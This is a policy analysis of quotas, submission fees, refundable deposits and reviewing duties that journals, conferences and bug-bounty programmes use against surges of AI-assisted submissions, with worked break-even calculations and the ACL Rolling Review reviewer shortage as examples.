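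Lawford's author also has all the papers ready at once, whereas real authors finish them one at a time, which probably makes curation less effective. The length of the quota period therefore matters a lot. arXiv's limit of two papers a month allows 24 a year, so somebody who writes 20 a year can post all of them by spreading them out. This limit delays some papers but doesn't force the author to choose among them, whereas a limit of three a year would. Short periods mostly smooth out arrivals, and authors have to be selective only when the period is long or the limit is very low.

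A quota can count submissions or acceptances. Lawford favours counting first-round submissions, because a limit only on acceptances gives authors no reason to choose which papers to submit. Invited revisions can be exempt, since the journal has already decided to keep reviewing them.

A quota may also change what authors write. arXiv complains about "salami papers", where researchers split one study into several small publications. A quota gives researchers a reason to combine these into one paper. Readers will probably prefer that, but the combined paper takes longer to review, so the review load falls proportionally less than the number of papers.

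Curation does more harm with bug reports because it delays the reporting of real flaws. If a researcher's agent has found 50 flaws and the quota is two reports a month, the researcher will presumably start with the most serious ones, as a triager would want, but the last won't reach the triager for about two years. Security teams could use a quota to set the order of reports, but they would need some exception for dangerous flaws. Quotas are also rigid in general, since an author gets the same number of slots in a good year as in a bad one, whereas a fee would let the number vary.

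### Charging every author

arXiv charges one person for each paper, but most author quotas charge everybody on the list, according to Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*. This prevents co-authors from taking turns, but it makes joint work expensive. If a senior researcher who supervises many projects reaches the limit, junior colleagues can't submit their joint papers either, even if they have hardly used their own allowances.

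An alternative is to divide each paper's slot among its authors, so that a paper with five authors uses a fifth of a slot from each. Shah shows that this encourages people to pad their author lists. Someone who has two slots and writes alone can submit two papers. By adding four names to every paper, that person would use only 0.2 slots per paper and could submit ten.

Adding names also dilutes the lead author's credit, but not by enough to cancel the gain. Shah uses a model in which the lead author of a paper with a authors gets 1/H_a of the credit, where H_a = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a. For five authors, H_a is 2.28, so the lead author gets 44% of the credit. Ten such papers bring the lead author as much credit as 4.4 solo papers, compared with 2 for working alone. The four co-authors each use their whole quota on these papers, but they may never have needed those slots.

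Padding is pointless if the charge falls no faster than the credit. A charge of 1/H_a is the lowest that meets this condition, so it is as generous to real collaborations as possible without rewarding fake ones. Shah then adds a fixed part to the charge, because every author benefits from having a name on the paper and adds to the congestion, however many other authors there are. The resulting *harmonic quota* charges each author

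f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) / H_a

out of a budget of N₁. Here N₁ is the number of papers allowed to somebody who always works alone, and N∞ is a ceiling that nobody can exceed by adding co-authors.

If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, the charge is 0.1 + 0.9/H_a. A paper with five authors takes 0.1 + 0.9/2.28, or about 0.49, from each author's budget of 2, so a person who always writes in groups of five can submit four papers. Leading all four earns that person as much credit as 1.75 solo papers, less than the 2 they could get by working alone.

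The harmonic rule's limit rises very slowly with team size. Someone who always writes with 99 others may submit only seven papers, far below the ceiling of 20. Shah therefore offers a generalised version, in which the organiser chooses a realistic team size and how many papers members of such teams may submit. In the table, the generalised rule allows ten papers to people who always work in teams of 20. All four rules allow two solo papers.

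| Authors on each paper | Full charge for everyone | Harmonic quota | Generalised harmonic quota | Charge split equally |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 |

The generalised rule can make padding author lists worthwhile again. Leading ten papers with 20 authors each earns about as much credit as 2.8 solo papers, so a person who would otherwise work alone gains by adding 19 names. Shah acknowledges this and leaves organisers to choose between generosity to large teams and resistance to manipulation.

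The harmonic quota depends on its credit model matching how people assign credit. Shah cites surveys suggesting that people do discount credit in roughly this way. But if a hiring committee gives every author full credit for each paper, four papers with padded author lists count for more than two solo ones, and the quota no longer protects against padding.

Lawford reports that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an online journal, adopted a generalised harmonic quota on July 1, 2026, with an annual budget for each author. Its submissions had tripled in a year, and its editors had seen many people send four to six papers within a week or two. ICLR has also announced author limits for 2027.

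On the same day as TMLR, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* began a one-year pilot of a simpler and stricter rule, under which each paper counts in full toward every author's limit. The journal received 45–50 papers a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026, a rise that its editors attribute largely to generative AI (JPART, 2026). An author may submit three papers in a calendar year, but must stop until January after two desk rejections. Rejections after peer review don't count toward the second limit. For 2026 only, the limits are four papers and three desk rejections.

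The limit on desk rejections takes away at most one submission a year, even from weak authors. If an author keeps submitting, waits for each decision, and each paper has a probability d of desk rejection, the expected number of submissions is 3 − d². Desk-rejection rates at *Organization Science* were roughly 44% for the lowest-AI submissions and 70% for the highest-AI ones. At those rates, the expected numbers are 2.8 and 2.5 papers a year, so nearly all of the restriction comes from the overall limit of three.

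The desk-rejection limit may be more useful for its effect on co-authors. A careless paper counts against every co-author, so each has a reason to read the draft properly before it is submitted. The editors feel that quality control is being pushed onto journals, and they want authors to take back responsibility for it. They plan to review the pilot in June 2027.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, limits researchers to six grant applications a year, as Shah notes. This is more generous than JPART's limit, but researchers who can produce applications quickly must still choose which ones to send each year. If a researcher had an agent draft 40 applications and sent the best six, those six would have a mean value of 0.91 under Lawford's assumptions. Curation may also work better for grants than for papers, because applicants have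 fewer comparable places to send a rejected or unsent proposal.

A quota isn't always enough. According to Lawford, *California Management Review* introduced fees in September 2026 because its existing submission caps could not handle a sharp rise in manuscripts.

### Missing names and extra accounts

When a submission counts against every author's quota, a team can avoid the limit by leaving somebody off the paper. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, suspects that this is the main effect of caps. At ICLR 2025, the most prolific author was on 42 submissions and the hundredth most prolific was on 14. For first-author submissions alone, the figures were 7 and 3. First authors usually do most of the work, so people with dozens of submissions are unlikely to be central to all of them. If a conference limited everyone to ten papers, the person with 42 could take their name off 32, and referees would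 still receive all 42.

Zhong admits that there is no direct evidence for this yet. The ICLR figures also predate the current agents, and TMLR's experience suggests that some individuals now submit in bursts. Supervisors want credit and junior authors want a well-known name on their paper, so some teams might hold back a weak paper rather than drop an author. If they do remove a contributor, readers no longer know who is responsible for the work. That would be particularly bad for JPART, which introduced its cap partly to make authors more accountable.

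Zhong's broader argument is that most of the excess comes from many people who each submit unready work, or keep resubmitting rejected work, because they lose almost nothing by trying. This is harder to answer, because per-author limits barely affect people who send one or two papers each. The argument may apply less to arXiv, if Dietterich is right that a small group takes up so much of the moderators' time, but it could easily apply to conferences.

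People can also get round a quota by pretending to be several people, a tactic called a *Sybil attack*. If an account costs c to set up and allows K submissions before its owner discards it, avoiding the quota adds c/K to the cost of each submission. In the earlier example of a $1 report and a $500 bounty, an account that costs 10 cents and allows two reports would raise the cost of each report to $1.05. The chance of earning the bounty needed to break even would rise only from one in 500 to about one in 476, so the quota would make almost no difference. If a new account cost $200, each report would cost $101 and would need a chance of about one in five.

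Curation fails too, because somebody with enough accounts can send everything and never has to choose.

Academic authors have little reason to use false names to get around quotas, because they would lose credit for the resulting publication, such as a paper in TMLR. This is even harder to do at the NIH, since grants normally go through the applicant's employer. arXiv is more exposed because it counts each paper against the submitter's limit, and the submitter need not be the author who benefits most. However, since January, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, so opening a new account is no longer enough to get around the limit.

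A per-account limit on a code-hosting site can restrain an overeager newcomer with an agent, because people who want a public record of their work want it all under one name. It won't stop somebody who is only after bounty money or is trying out an agent on other people's projects. Opening an account takes little more than an email address, so they can abandon one when it reaches the limit and open another.

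A project could instead cap the total number of open pull requests from all outsiders, so extra accounts wouldn't raise the limit. But if the cap is 20, one person with 20 accounts can fill it and shut out everyone else.

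## Fees, deposits and stakes

People can get around a per-person quota by opening extra accounts, but not a per-submission charge, because somebody with 20 accounts pays as much per submission as somebody with one.

A *fee* is a nonrefundable payment for each submission. A *deposit*, which blockchain companies often call a *stake*, is money that the submitter loses only if a reviewer judges the submission invalid or abusive. The choice between these two criteria matters because a submitter can lose the deposit through an honest mistake if the rule covers invalid submissions, but not if it covers only abusive ones. *Proof-of-work* requires the submitter's computer to solve a puzzle before the channel accepts a submission. Like a fee, this burdens the submitter, but nobody receives a payment.

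### The break-even chance

Let R be the reward for a valid submission, c the cost of producing it, and p the chance that a reviewer judges it valid. Without any charge, it is worth sending if pR is at least c. A fee F simply adds to the cost, so the condition becomes

p ≥ (c + F) / R.

A deposit D costs the submitter money only when the submission fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. It is worth sending if pR − c − (1 − p)D ≥ 0, which rearranges to

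p ≥ (c + D) / (R + D).

Suppose a valid bug report earns $1,000. If a report takes $200 of labour to write, people send only those with at least a 20% chance of being valid. If an agent writes it for $1, the threshold drops to 0.1%. A fee of $199 brings the threshold back to 20%, and so does a deposit of about $249. The deposit has to be larger because the submitter gets it back if the report is valid.

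The fee and the deposit keep out the same reports, but people whose reports are usually right lose much less money under the deposit. The table gives the expected profit on a report that costs $1 to write.

| Chance of being judged valid | No charge | $199 fee | $249 deposit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $99 | −$100 | −$125 |
| 20% | $199 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $499 | $300 | $375 |
| 90% | $899 | $700 | $874 |

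In security, a 20% threshold could keep out real flaws, since 100 reports with a 10% chance each contain about ten, but submitters can check their reports instead of dropping them. Suppose another $20 of agent time shows for certain whether a report is right. Without a deposit, a submitter earns an average of $99 per report by sending it unchecked and $79 by checking first, so nobody checks and the triager gets all 100. With the $249 deposit, the submitter loses an average of $125 on each unchecked report but still earns $79 by checking first, and so checks all 100 and sends only the ten or so that are right.

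In this example, a $25 deposit is just large enough to make checking worthwhile, because a submitter who skips the check would lose $22.50 on average, which is more than the check costs. Real checks are less conclusive, but the best argument for deposits is probably that a small one can shift the checking to submitters while real flaws still get reported.

Deposits do very little to reduce the number of valid reports, because the senders get their money back. A fee at least raises money that could pay for more reviewing.

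### When reviewers make mistakes

The p in these formulas is the chance that the reviewer says yes, which isn't the same as the chance that the report is right. If a report is right with probability q, and reviewers wrongly reject a share a of valid reports and wrongly accept a share b of invalid ones, then

p = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

If someone submits only valid reports and the triager wrongly rejects one in ten, the $249 deposit costs them about $25 per report on average. The wrong rejections also reduce their expected reward by $100 per report, but that would happen without a deposit too. The $199 fee would cost them far more, since they would pay it on every report.

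Triage mistakes do more harm to submitters who are less sure of their reports. If a report has a 30% chance of being right, its expected profit under the deposit is $125 with a perfect triager and $87 with one who wrongly rejects a tenth of valid reports. With that error rate, a report needs about a 22% chance of being right to be worth sending, up from 20%.

Wrong acceptances can make worthless reports profitable. If 5% of them get through, each one submitted earns $49 on average after the $1 production cost. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, makes the same point about sloppy papers. A $52 deposit would make worthless reports unprofitable, even if the triager gets no better at spotting them.

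The right deposit also depends on the reward. If a minor flaw pays only $100, a reporter needs a 72% chance of success to justify a $249 deposit. If the project pays nothing, as at curl since it ended its bounty, a reporter would risk $249 for no financial reward, and people who report flaws as a favour will probably stop.

These thresholds assume that submitters care only about their average profit. A researcher with $500 and a 50% chance of success on each report expects to make $375 per report, but has a one in four chance of losing the first two deposits, which would leave almost nothing to stake. A company with $50,000 can ignore this risk. Deposits also tie up money while the triager decides, so having 50 reports pending at $249 each requires over $12,000. In practice, deposits partly work as a limit on how many reports someone can submit, and the limit is higher for wealthier submitters.

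### Postage for email

Computer scientists first worked out these ideas to deal with spam. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender to compute a moderately difficult function for each message. The delay would hardly matter for one message to a friend but would add up over a million messages to strangers.

Adam Back's Hashcash, proposed in 1997, is the best-known version. The sender's computer searches for a number that, combined with the recipient's address and the date, produces a *hash* (a scrambled output of fixed length) starting with a set number of binary zeros. The computer can find this number only by guessing, which takes about a million tries on average for 20 zeros, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation.

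If each message requires a ten-second puzzle, one machine can send 8,640 messages a day, and a spammer who wants to send a million a day needs 116 machines. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected that spammers can get those machines by hijacking other people's. They estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable and how hard it would have to be to hold back a spammer with hijacked machines, and got similar answers. Using records from a large internet provider, they then found that a significant number of legitimate senders could not have sent their usual amount of email at that difficulty.

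Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash (2004) suggested a refundable payment in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication*. A stranger would place an *attention bond* with a third party, and the recipient, after reading the message, could take the money or release it to the sender. The sender knows things about the message that no filter can detect, and the bond makes the sender act on them. They argued that this would sometimes work better than a perfect, free filter, because it can also let through a message that matters a lot to the sender and pay the recipient for the trouble.

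None of these schemes became a standard requirement for delivering email. Senders and recipients would have had to adopt them together, because the first person to demand postage would mostly have lost mail. Bonds also needed a cheap way to move very small sums. Meanwhile, spam filters improved without requiring anything from honest senders.

A journal or bounty programme avoids the adoption problem because it controls its own channel and can impose a charge alone. But the charge must be much higher than for email. A spam message earns its sender a tiny fraction of a cent, so even a one-cent stamp might stop it, while a bug report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $10 on average. Charging that much through computing puzzles is particularly awkward. If an hour on one processor core costs 5 cents, a puzzle equivalent to the $199 fee would keep a core busy for about five and a half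 months, and companies running thousands of agents probably buy computing more cheaply than a student does.

### Stakes in bug bounties

Several bounty programmes for blockchain software now use something close to the attention bond. The rules in Code4rena's *Bounties* require a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital token worth $25, for every report. Submitters get it back if the report is valid or the project decides not to fix the problem, and lose it if the report is invalid or spam. The platform generally accepts only flaws in its two most serious categories. If one of those pays $10,000 and a report costs $1 to produce, the deposit raises the chance of success needed to break even from one in 10,000 to about one in 386. Submitters can still profit from long shots at those odds, so a deposit this small has to work mainly by making them check their reports first.

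Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a more forgiving rule. Each project decides whether to require a deposit and how much, with $100 given as an example. Submitters get the deposit back if a legitimate report turns out to be invalid, but lose it for low-effort or AI-generated reports, repeated abuse, or deliberately calling a trivial problem critical. Penalizing exaggerated severity is useful because a higher rating moves a report ahead of others in the queue.

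The forgiving rule protects honest people, but it weakens the deterrent against plausible reports that turn out to be wrong, which take triagers the most time. Suppose the reward is $1,000, the deposit is $100 and a report costs $1 to produce. If every invalid report loses its deposit, an agent breaks even when 9.2% of its reports are valid. If only reports recognised as abusive lose their deposits, and triagers recognise half of the agent's invalid reports as abusive, the break-even rate falls to 4.9%. If they recognise a tenth, it falls to 1.1%.

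Cantina kept these aims in a later version of its rules, under which it also refunds deposits for reports outside the bounty's scope. The rules still list "AI-generated" as a reason to take the deposit, which seems out of date when so many AI-assisted reports describe real bugs. Cantina returns the deposit for any confirmed finding, so the wording mostly affects people who used AI and made an honest mistake.

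Under Sherlock's *platform rules*, researchers never get their deposit back for reporting a bug that is publicly known or came from an earlier audit, which encourages them to search first. A project can't dismiss a report as known without clear evidence that the bug was public before the report arrived. Duplicates of unpublished reports, like many of those at curl, are harder to treat fairly because researchers can't see each other's private reports.

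In a Sherlock audit contest, where researchers compete to find flaws in one piece of code, the winnings can serve as the stake. According to a reader's comment on a blog post about deposits, researchers get paid only if they find at least two valid bugs and more than 20% of their reports are valid. Somebody with three valid bugs can submit 11 invalid reports and still get paid, but a twelfth would lower their share to exactly 20% and forfeit all their winnings. Poor newcomers don't need cash to enter, but the rule doesn't deter somebody with no winnings to lose.

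The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, charges a fee instead. Submitters have to "burn" a small amount of Ethereum's currency, ETH, by sending it where nobody can spend it, and they get no refund even for a valid report. Rewards in its *bug bounty* range from $2,000 for a minor flaw to $1 million for a critical one. If the burn were worth $10, a report would need at least a 0.5% chance of the smallest reward to justify the fee, but only a one in 100,000 chance of the largest.

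None of these programmes gives figures on how its charge has affected the number or quality of reports. The Ethereum Foundation warns on its submission form that replies will probably take several days because of a large increase in reports. This increase doesn't show that the burn has failed, since reports might have risen even more without it.

### When the judge keeps the money

In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, BitTorrent creator Bram Cohen argues that a deposit of even $100 would make a large difference. He doesn't think most bad reports come from pure spammers. Some senders probably do substantial work to train and filter bug-finding models and have a real but low success rate, but they leave the bounty's owner to pay for checking the failures. Cohen would refund anyone who made an earnest mistake, and would switch to a fee if arguments about who was earnest took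 too much time.

Cohen also points out that a scammer could invent a project full of security holes, collect deposits and never pay a reward. At $25 each, 1,000 reports would bring in $25,000. Honest companies face a milder conflict of interest. A company that wrongly rejects a valid $1,000 report saves $1,000, and keeping a $249 deposit raises its gain to $1,249. The deposit matters most in borderline cases where no reward is at stake, because a company that calls a mistake "abusive" instead of "earnest" keeps the money and loses only some goodwill.

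Burning forfeited deposits removes this temptation, but then nobody pays the triager for the wasted hour. The reader who described Sherlock's rule suggested giving the deposits to charity, which also leaves the triager unpaid but does some good. A third party can also hold the deposit and hear appeals. At Code4rena, the project normally judges reports on its own software, and a researcher can appeal to judges whom Code4rena's staff choose with the project's permission. The project's role in appointing them weakens the appeal.

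The organisation keeps the fee whether it accepts or rejects a submission, so the fee gives a reviewer no reason to reject any particular one. But the organisation has a reason to attract hopeless submissions and spend little on rejecting them.

### What journals charge

Some economics journals were charging submission fees well before language models. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveyed the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers and found that 113 (22.6%) charged a fee in July 2026. Among the top 50, 68% charged, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143. AI search agents collected the data, and the survey counted 337 journals as free only because the agents found no fee. Still, in 141 of 146 cases, a second automated collection agreed with the first about whether the journal charged.

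Fourie also compared 66 of the journals with a list from 2019. Twenty-three had raised an existing fee and one had lowered its fee, but only one had introduced an ordinary fee and two had dropped theirs.

A fee of $143 probably deters only papers with very little chance of acceptance. A rejected author can still try the next journal down, so acceptance is worth only the difference in value between publishing in the two journals. If that difference is $4,000, then ignoring delays, the fee deters papers with less than a 3.6% chance of acceptance.

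Fourie's model counts waiting as a cost to the author. If waiting for a decision is equivalent to paying $300, the total cost of submitting is $443, and the threshold rises to 11%. A journal that sped up its decisions until waiting cost only $100 would need a fee of $343 to keep the same threshold. A slow journal can therefore limit submissions with a low fee, although waiting probably deters an ambitious junior researcher more than somebody who has 50 AI-written papers under review. Lawford cites a 2013 model by Cotton in which combining moderate fees and moderate delays screens authors best.

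Some recent fees have little to do with AI. Management Science's *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025) explains that the journal has charged $79 per new paper since August 2025 to pay for checking authors' data and code. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* has mixed reasons for its fee. According to *JPAM Membership Requirement*, a notice from APPAM, the association behind the journal, submissions have nearly doubled since generative AI became widely available, and some seem to be AI-generated, but royalties from the publisher have also been falling. From summer 2026, authors must either pay $100 per paper ($40 for students) or join the association. Members can submit as many papers as they like, so the rule doesn't discourage them from submitting more. *California Management Review*, which added its fee because its caps weren't enough, is the clearest example of a journal using a fee to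 control volume.

Charging only for accepted submissions screens out almost no one. In the $1,000 bounty example, taking $199 from each successful report would raise the threshold from 0.1% to just 0.125%. Management Science considered charging for acceptance but decided that it would bring in money too slowly, require a much higher price, and make people suspect that authors could buy a favourable decision. The journal also doesn't refund fees for desk-rejected papers. Such refunds would make submission cheapest for authors who expect a desk rejection, and those are mostly the authors a fee should discourage.

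A journal could take a deposit that authors lose only if their paper is desk-rejected. *Organization Science* desk-rejects about 44% of papers with the least AI writing and 70% of those with the most. At those rates, a $143 deposit would cost the first group about $63 per paper on average and the second about $100. The difference is modest because editors desk-reject so many ordinary papers. Deposits work better for bug reports, where a careful person can usually avoid being wrong.

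### Where the deterred papers go

A journal that deters a paper saves its own referees some work, but the author may send it elsewhere. If an author prepared to try three journals skips one because of its fee and tries another instead, referees as a group do as much work as before. They save work only if the author gives up earlier or moves to a journal that uses fewer referees per paper.

Fourie expresses this as a chain. If an author tries another journal after each failure with probability r, and can try up to five, the expected number of submissions is

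1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴.

For r = 0.5, the average is 1.94 submissions per paper, and if authors never give up, it is 5. A fee that reduced r from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the average to 1.65, cutting submissions by 15%. A fee that left r unchanged would only change where authors submit. Since lower-ranked journals rarely charge, an author who won't pay can usually find a free alternative. We can't tell from Fourie's census how many do, because it records prices, not how authors responded to them.

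The fee could still help the system if journals used it to pay referees. If a journal sends a share s of papers to referees and gets k reports on each, a fee F can fund a payment of F/(sk) per report. At the median fee of $143, a journal that sends half of its papers to referees could pay $143 per report if it gets two reports on each paper, or $95 if it gets three. Fourie found that only ten journals paid referees in some form. According to *The Revenue of Finance Journals* (2025), Elsevier's standard policy is to return part of its submission fees to referees, and frequent referees may be exempt from the fees.

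IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, set a fee of $100 per submission but waived it for "primary" papers, those whose authors have no other paper at the conference (*Primary Paper Initiative*, 2025). It promised to use all of the proceeds to reward reviewers, according to IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition*. The policy protects people with a single paper and charges the prolific authors whom a quota would block.

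### Fees compared with quotas

Lawford compares a quota with a fee set to produce the same expected number of submissions. As before, each author has M papers with values between 0 and 1. Under the quota, authors send their best K papers. Under the fee, they send every paper whose value to them exceeds what the fee costs them.

When each person has ten papers and submits two on average, the reviewed papers have an average value of 0.90 under the fee and 0.86 under the quota, provided everyone responds to the fee in the same way. The fee does better because someone with four excellent papers can submit all four and someone with none can submit nothing, whereas the quota gives each of them two slots.

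The fee loses this advantage if some authors feel it more than others. People who hardly notice it send papers from further down their list, while those who feel it strongly hold back better ones. Lawford measures the difference with the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee divided by the average. In the simplest case, where all authors are equally good and the fee excludes nobody completely, the quota does at least as well if

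CV² ≥ K / [(M − K)(M + 1)].

For M = 10 and K = 2, the critical CV is 0.151. If half the authors are about 15% less sensitive to the fee than average and half are about 15% more sensitive, the first group sends 3.2 papers each, the second sends 0.8, and the quota and the fee perform equally well. Real differences are surely larger, since a professor with a grant may not even notice a $143 charge that an unfunded student pays out of pocket.

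A fee's effect on the average quality of reviewed papers also depends on which authors can afford it. Average quality rises if the authors with the best papers have the most money, because their papers then get a larger share of the reviewing, and falls if those authors are poor.

The problem can get worse as papers become easier to write, because the journal must keep raising the fee to receive the same number. Suppose half of the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the other half, and the journal wants two papers per author on average. Once each author has 12 papers, the fee is so high that the more sensitive half don't submit even their best work, while the other half submit four papers each. The average quality of the reviewed papers is 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a quota. As the number of papers grows further, this gap disappears, but the fee still excludes half of the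 authors.

Complete exclusion depends on papers having a maximum value. If some papers could be worth almost any amount, even the most fee-sensitive author would occasionally pay. And if authors' sensitivity varied smoothly instead of falling into two groups, they would drop out gradually. Lawford also ignores that the journal could spend the fees on extra reviewing, which biases the comparison towards the quota. A journal can use both, with a fee to discourage marginal papers and a quota to stop one rich author from sending 50.

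### Waivers

A journal can reduce the harm to poorer authors by not charging them. Of the 500 journals in the census, 88 offered waivers to authors from low-income countries and 18 offered a student rate. Fourie cites work by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan (2023) suggesting that fees narrow the choice of journals for accounting and finance researchers with fewer resources.

A fee waiver reduces a journal's revenue and can also add to its reviewing work. Suppose 100 eligible authors would have paid $143 each, and a waiver attracts another 60 who wouldn't have. The journal loses $14,300 and has 60 more papers to assess. If those 60 papers are better than the average submission, the waiver raises the average quality of submissions, but nobody seems to have measured whether such papers are better. Papers that only the fee was keeping out may be quite different from the average paper by an eligible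 author.

Management Science waives its submission fee for members of its parent society, authors from poorer countries, and anyone who ticks a box saying they can't afford it, with no reason required. The journal's *Submission Fee Waivers* states that the journal doesn't verify this claim at submission. Editors and referees never learn who paid. This policy is generous and easy to administer, but a paper mill can tick the box too. The journal can tolerate some false claims because it introduced the fee to pay for data checks. A journal that wanted to keep out mass-produced papers would need stricter waivers, and its staff would have to judge who can't afford the fee.

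Waivers also bring back the Sybil problem. If each person's first submission is free, somebody with 20 accounts gets 20 free submissions, unless the journal checks identities.

### Charging for scope or reviewer time

The fees described so far are the same for every paper, apart from discounts. Achim shows why a flat fee can't solve the imitation problem, where weak researchers submit broad papers to look like strong researchers. A flat fee may persuade a researcher not to submit at all, but it doesn't change which kind of paper they prefer, because it adds the same amount to the cost of a narrow paper and a broad one.

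Charging a higher fee for broader papers can stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones. In the earlier example, low production costs left a weak researcher with a profit of 4 from imitation. Suppose a strong researcher gains 7, after production costs, by writing a broad paper instead of a narrow one. If the fee for a broad paper is between 4 and 7 units higher, weak researchers will write narrow papers and strong ones will still write broad ones, as long as submitting remains worthwhile for both. The fee difference replaces the production cost that AI removed. In Achim's worked example with two types of researcher, once production costs are low enough, such fees let an editor do as well as if they could observe quality directly.

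The difficulty is measuring scope. In the model, the editor sees it without effort, but real authors would have a reason to make an ambitious paper look modest on the submission form while presenting it as ambitious in the text. They could also split it into several narrow papers that are each cheap to submit.

Lawford and Achim both cite another analysis of optimal fees, *One Prompt, One Paper* by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026). According to Achim, its main result is that a well-chosen fee can prevent the welfare loss that a flood of AI-driven submissions would otherwise cause. This is more optimistic than Achim's and Lawford's results for flat fees, but the models address different problems. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi study growth in the number of submissions, whereas Achim holds the number of researchers fixed and studies what the editor can learn about them.

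Achim also considers a market in which researchers buy reviewer time directly. Each researcher chooses what to write and how much review to pay for, and the price rises until reviewers are willing to supply the hours. A weak researcher who wants a broad paper reviewed pays for all the time it takes, so the editor no longer needs to guess who is weak. In this market, cheaper production never leaves society worse off, after counting the costs of research and reviewing.

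This works only if researchers can buy good reviewing. Achim acknowledges that paying referees by the hour rewards slowness and paying them per report rewards haste. An author hoping for a careless referee would also happily pay for less scrutiny.

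## Asking submitters for reviewing work or checkable proof

A fee raises money, but somebody still has to find reviewers. Two other requirements help reviewers directly. Under a *reciprocal duty*, people who submit work must also review other people's. Reviewers can also spend less time on each submission by demanding evidence that is quick to check, such as a program that triggers the reported flaw.

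### The ACL Rolling Review overload

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) organises reviewing for the main conferences in computational linguistics. Each paper gets three reviewers and a meta-reviewer, who sums up the reviews (Reiter, 2026, *what is the purpose of acl conferences*). From April 2024, at least one author of every paper had to volunteer as a reviewer. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), some big labs named the same senior author as the volunteer on all their papers. If a lab submits 20 papers and its one volunteer writes four reviews, the lab uses 60 reviews and supplies four.

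ARR tried asking prolific authors to review in proportion to their submissions, but the rules became complicated and the big labs still did too little. In May 2025 it changed the policy so that any qualified author could be required to review. To qualify, an author needed at least two papers at the main ACL venues, plus a third either at a major AI venue or anywhere in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive.

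A year later, this system ran out of reviewers. The table uses the counts in ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). The last two rows are calculated from those counts, with three reviews and one area chair (ARR's name for a meta-reviewer) per paper.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
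| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Reviews per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

ARR's organisers lowered the threshold for reviewers and gave larger compulsory reviewing loads to authors with several submissions. Authors learned this only after submitting. Many had asked for a low load on an official form, then found that the form applied only to volunteers. ARR apologised for the poor communication. It refused to reduce anyone's load, because nobody was free to take over the work, but it let authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty. The organisers also admitted that the changes might make the reviews worse.

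Their letter described a "luxury problem" of too many "good-faith, properly formatted research papers". By September they sounded more concerned. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) mentions some outright spam and reports that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. First-time authors may be acting in good faith, but they aren't qualified to review. They submitted roughly 6,500 papers, which needed about 19,500 reviews, and did none of the reviewing. Without those papers, the average reviewer would have had three reviews to write instead of 4.8.

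Most of these authors had submitted only one paper, which supports Zhong's argument that the excess comes largely from many people who each submit a little.

### A reviewer for every paper

Since October 2026, ARR has guaranteed a review only to papers with a qualified "service contributor". The contributor doesn't have to be an author, but must vouch that the paper is ready for a top conference. One person can cover two papers in return for at most ten reviews. Papers without a contributor enter a lottery for the remaining review capacity, and ARR desk-rejects those not selected.

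The odds in the lottery depend on how hard the contributors work. Suppose 100 papers arrive, 62 of them with a contributor, and contributors write k reviews for each paper they cover. Those 62 papers use three reviews each, which leaves enough for

62(k − 3) / 3

of the other 38. If k is 4, the lottery has room for about 21 papers, so each has a 54% chance. If k is 5, the maximum, all 38 get in. If k is 3, none do. (Area chairs could still run out first.)

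This policy keeps the reviewing load within capacity no matter how many papers arrive. But the lottery ignores quality, so it is as likely to turn away a newcomer's good paper as a bad one. ARR considered exempting one submission per newcomer but decided against it because most newcomers submit only one paper. Instead, it has broadened the qualifications for reviewers and plans to match newcomers with mentors.

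Contributors must still do their reviews if ARR desk-rejects their paper, for example over its formatting. If a review takes four hours and a contributor writes four per paper, that adds up to 16 hours of skilled work. For a paper that an agent wrote in an afternoon, this may be most of the work of submitting. Using AI to write papers faster doesn't reduce the reviewing work, unless contributors get an AI to write their reviews too.

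Zhong calls compulsory reviewing for all eligible authors a "slow-acting poison". Someone who contributed one specialised part of a paper may be a poor judge of other papers, and people who review only to protect their own submission will probably do the minimum. Sanctions catch only blatant cases. CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because their authors had abandoned their reviews or written terrible ones. A reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper is much harder to punish.

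Zhong's evidence is mostly argument and anecdote, and nobody seems to have measured how much worse required reviewers are than volunteers. If they are much worse, Bergstrom and Gross's feedback loop applies. Lowering the threshold for reviewers would supply more hours of reviewing this year, but the extra mistakes would attract more weak papers next year.

### Credit for reviewing

Zhong proposes a currency called OpenReview Points, named after the website where many machine learning conferences run their reviewing. A standard review might earn 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another 3. A reviewer could spend 5 points to skip an assigned duty. An author could spend 50 for an extra expert review of a disputed paper, or 100 for free registration. These amounts are only illustrations.

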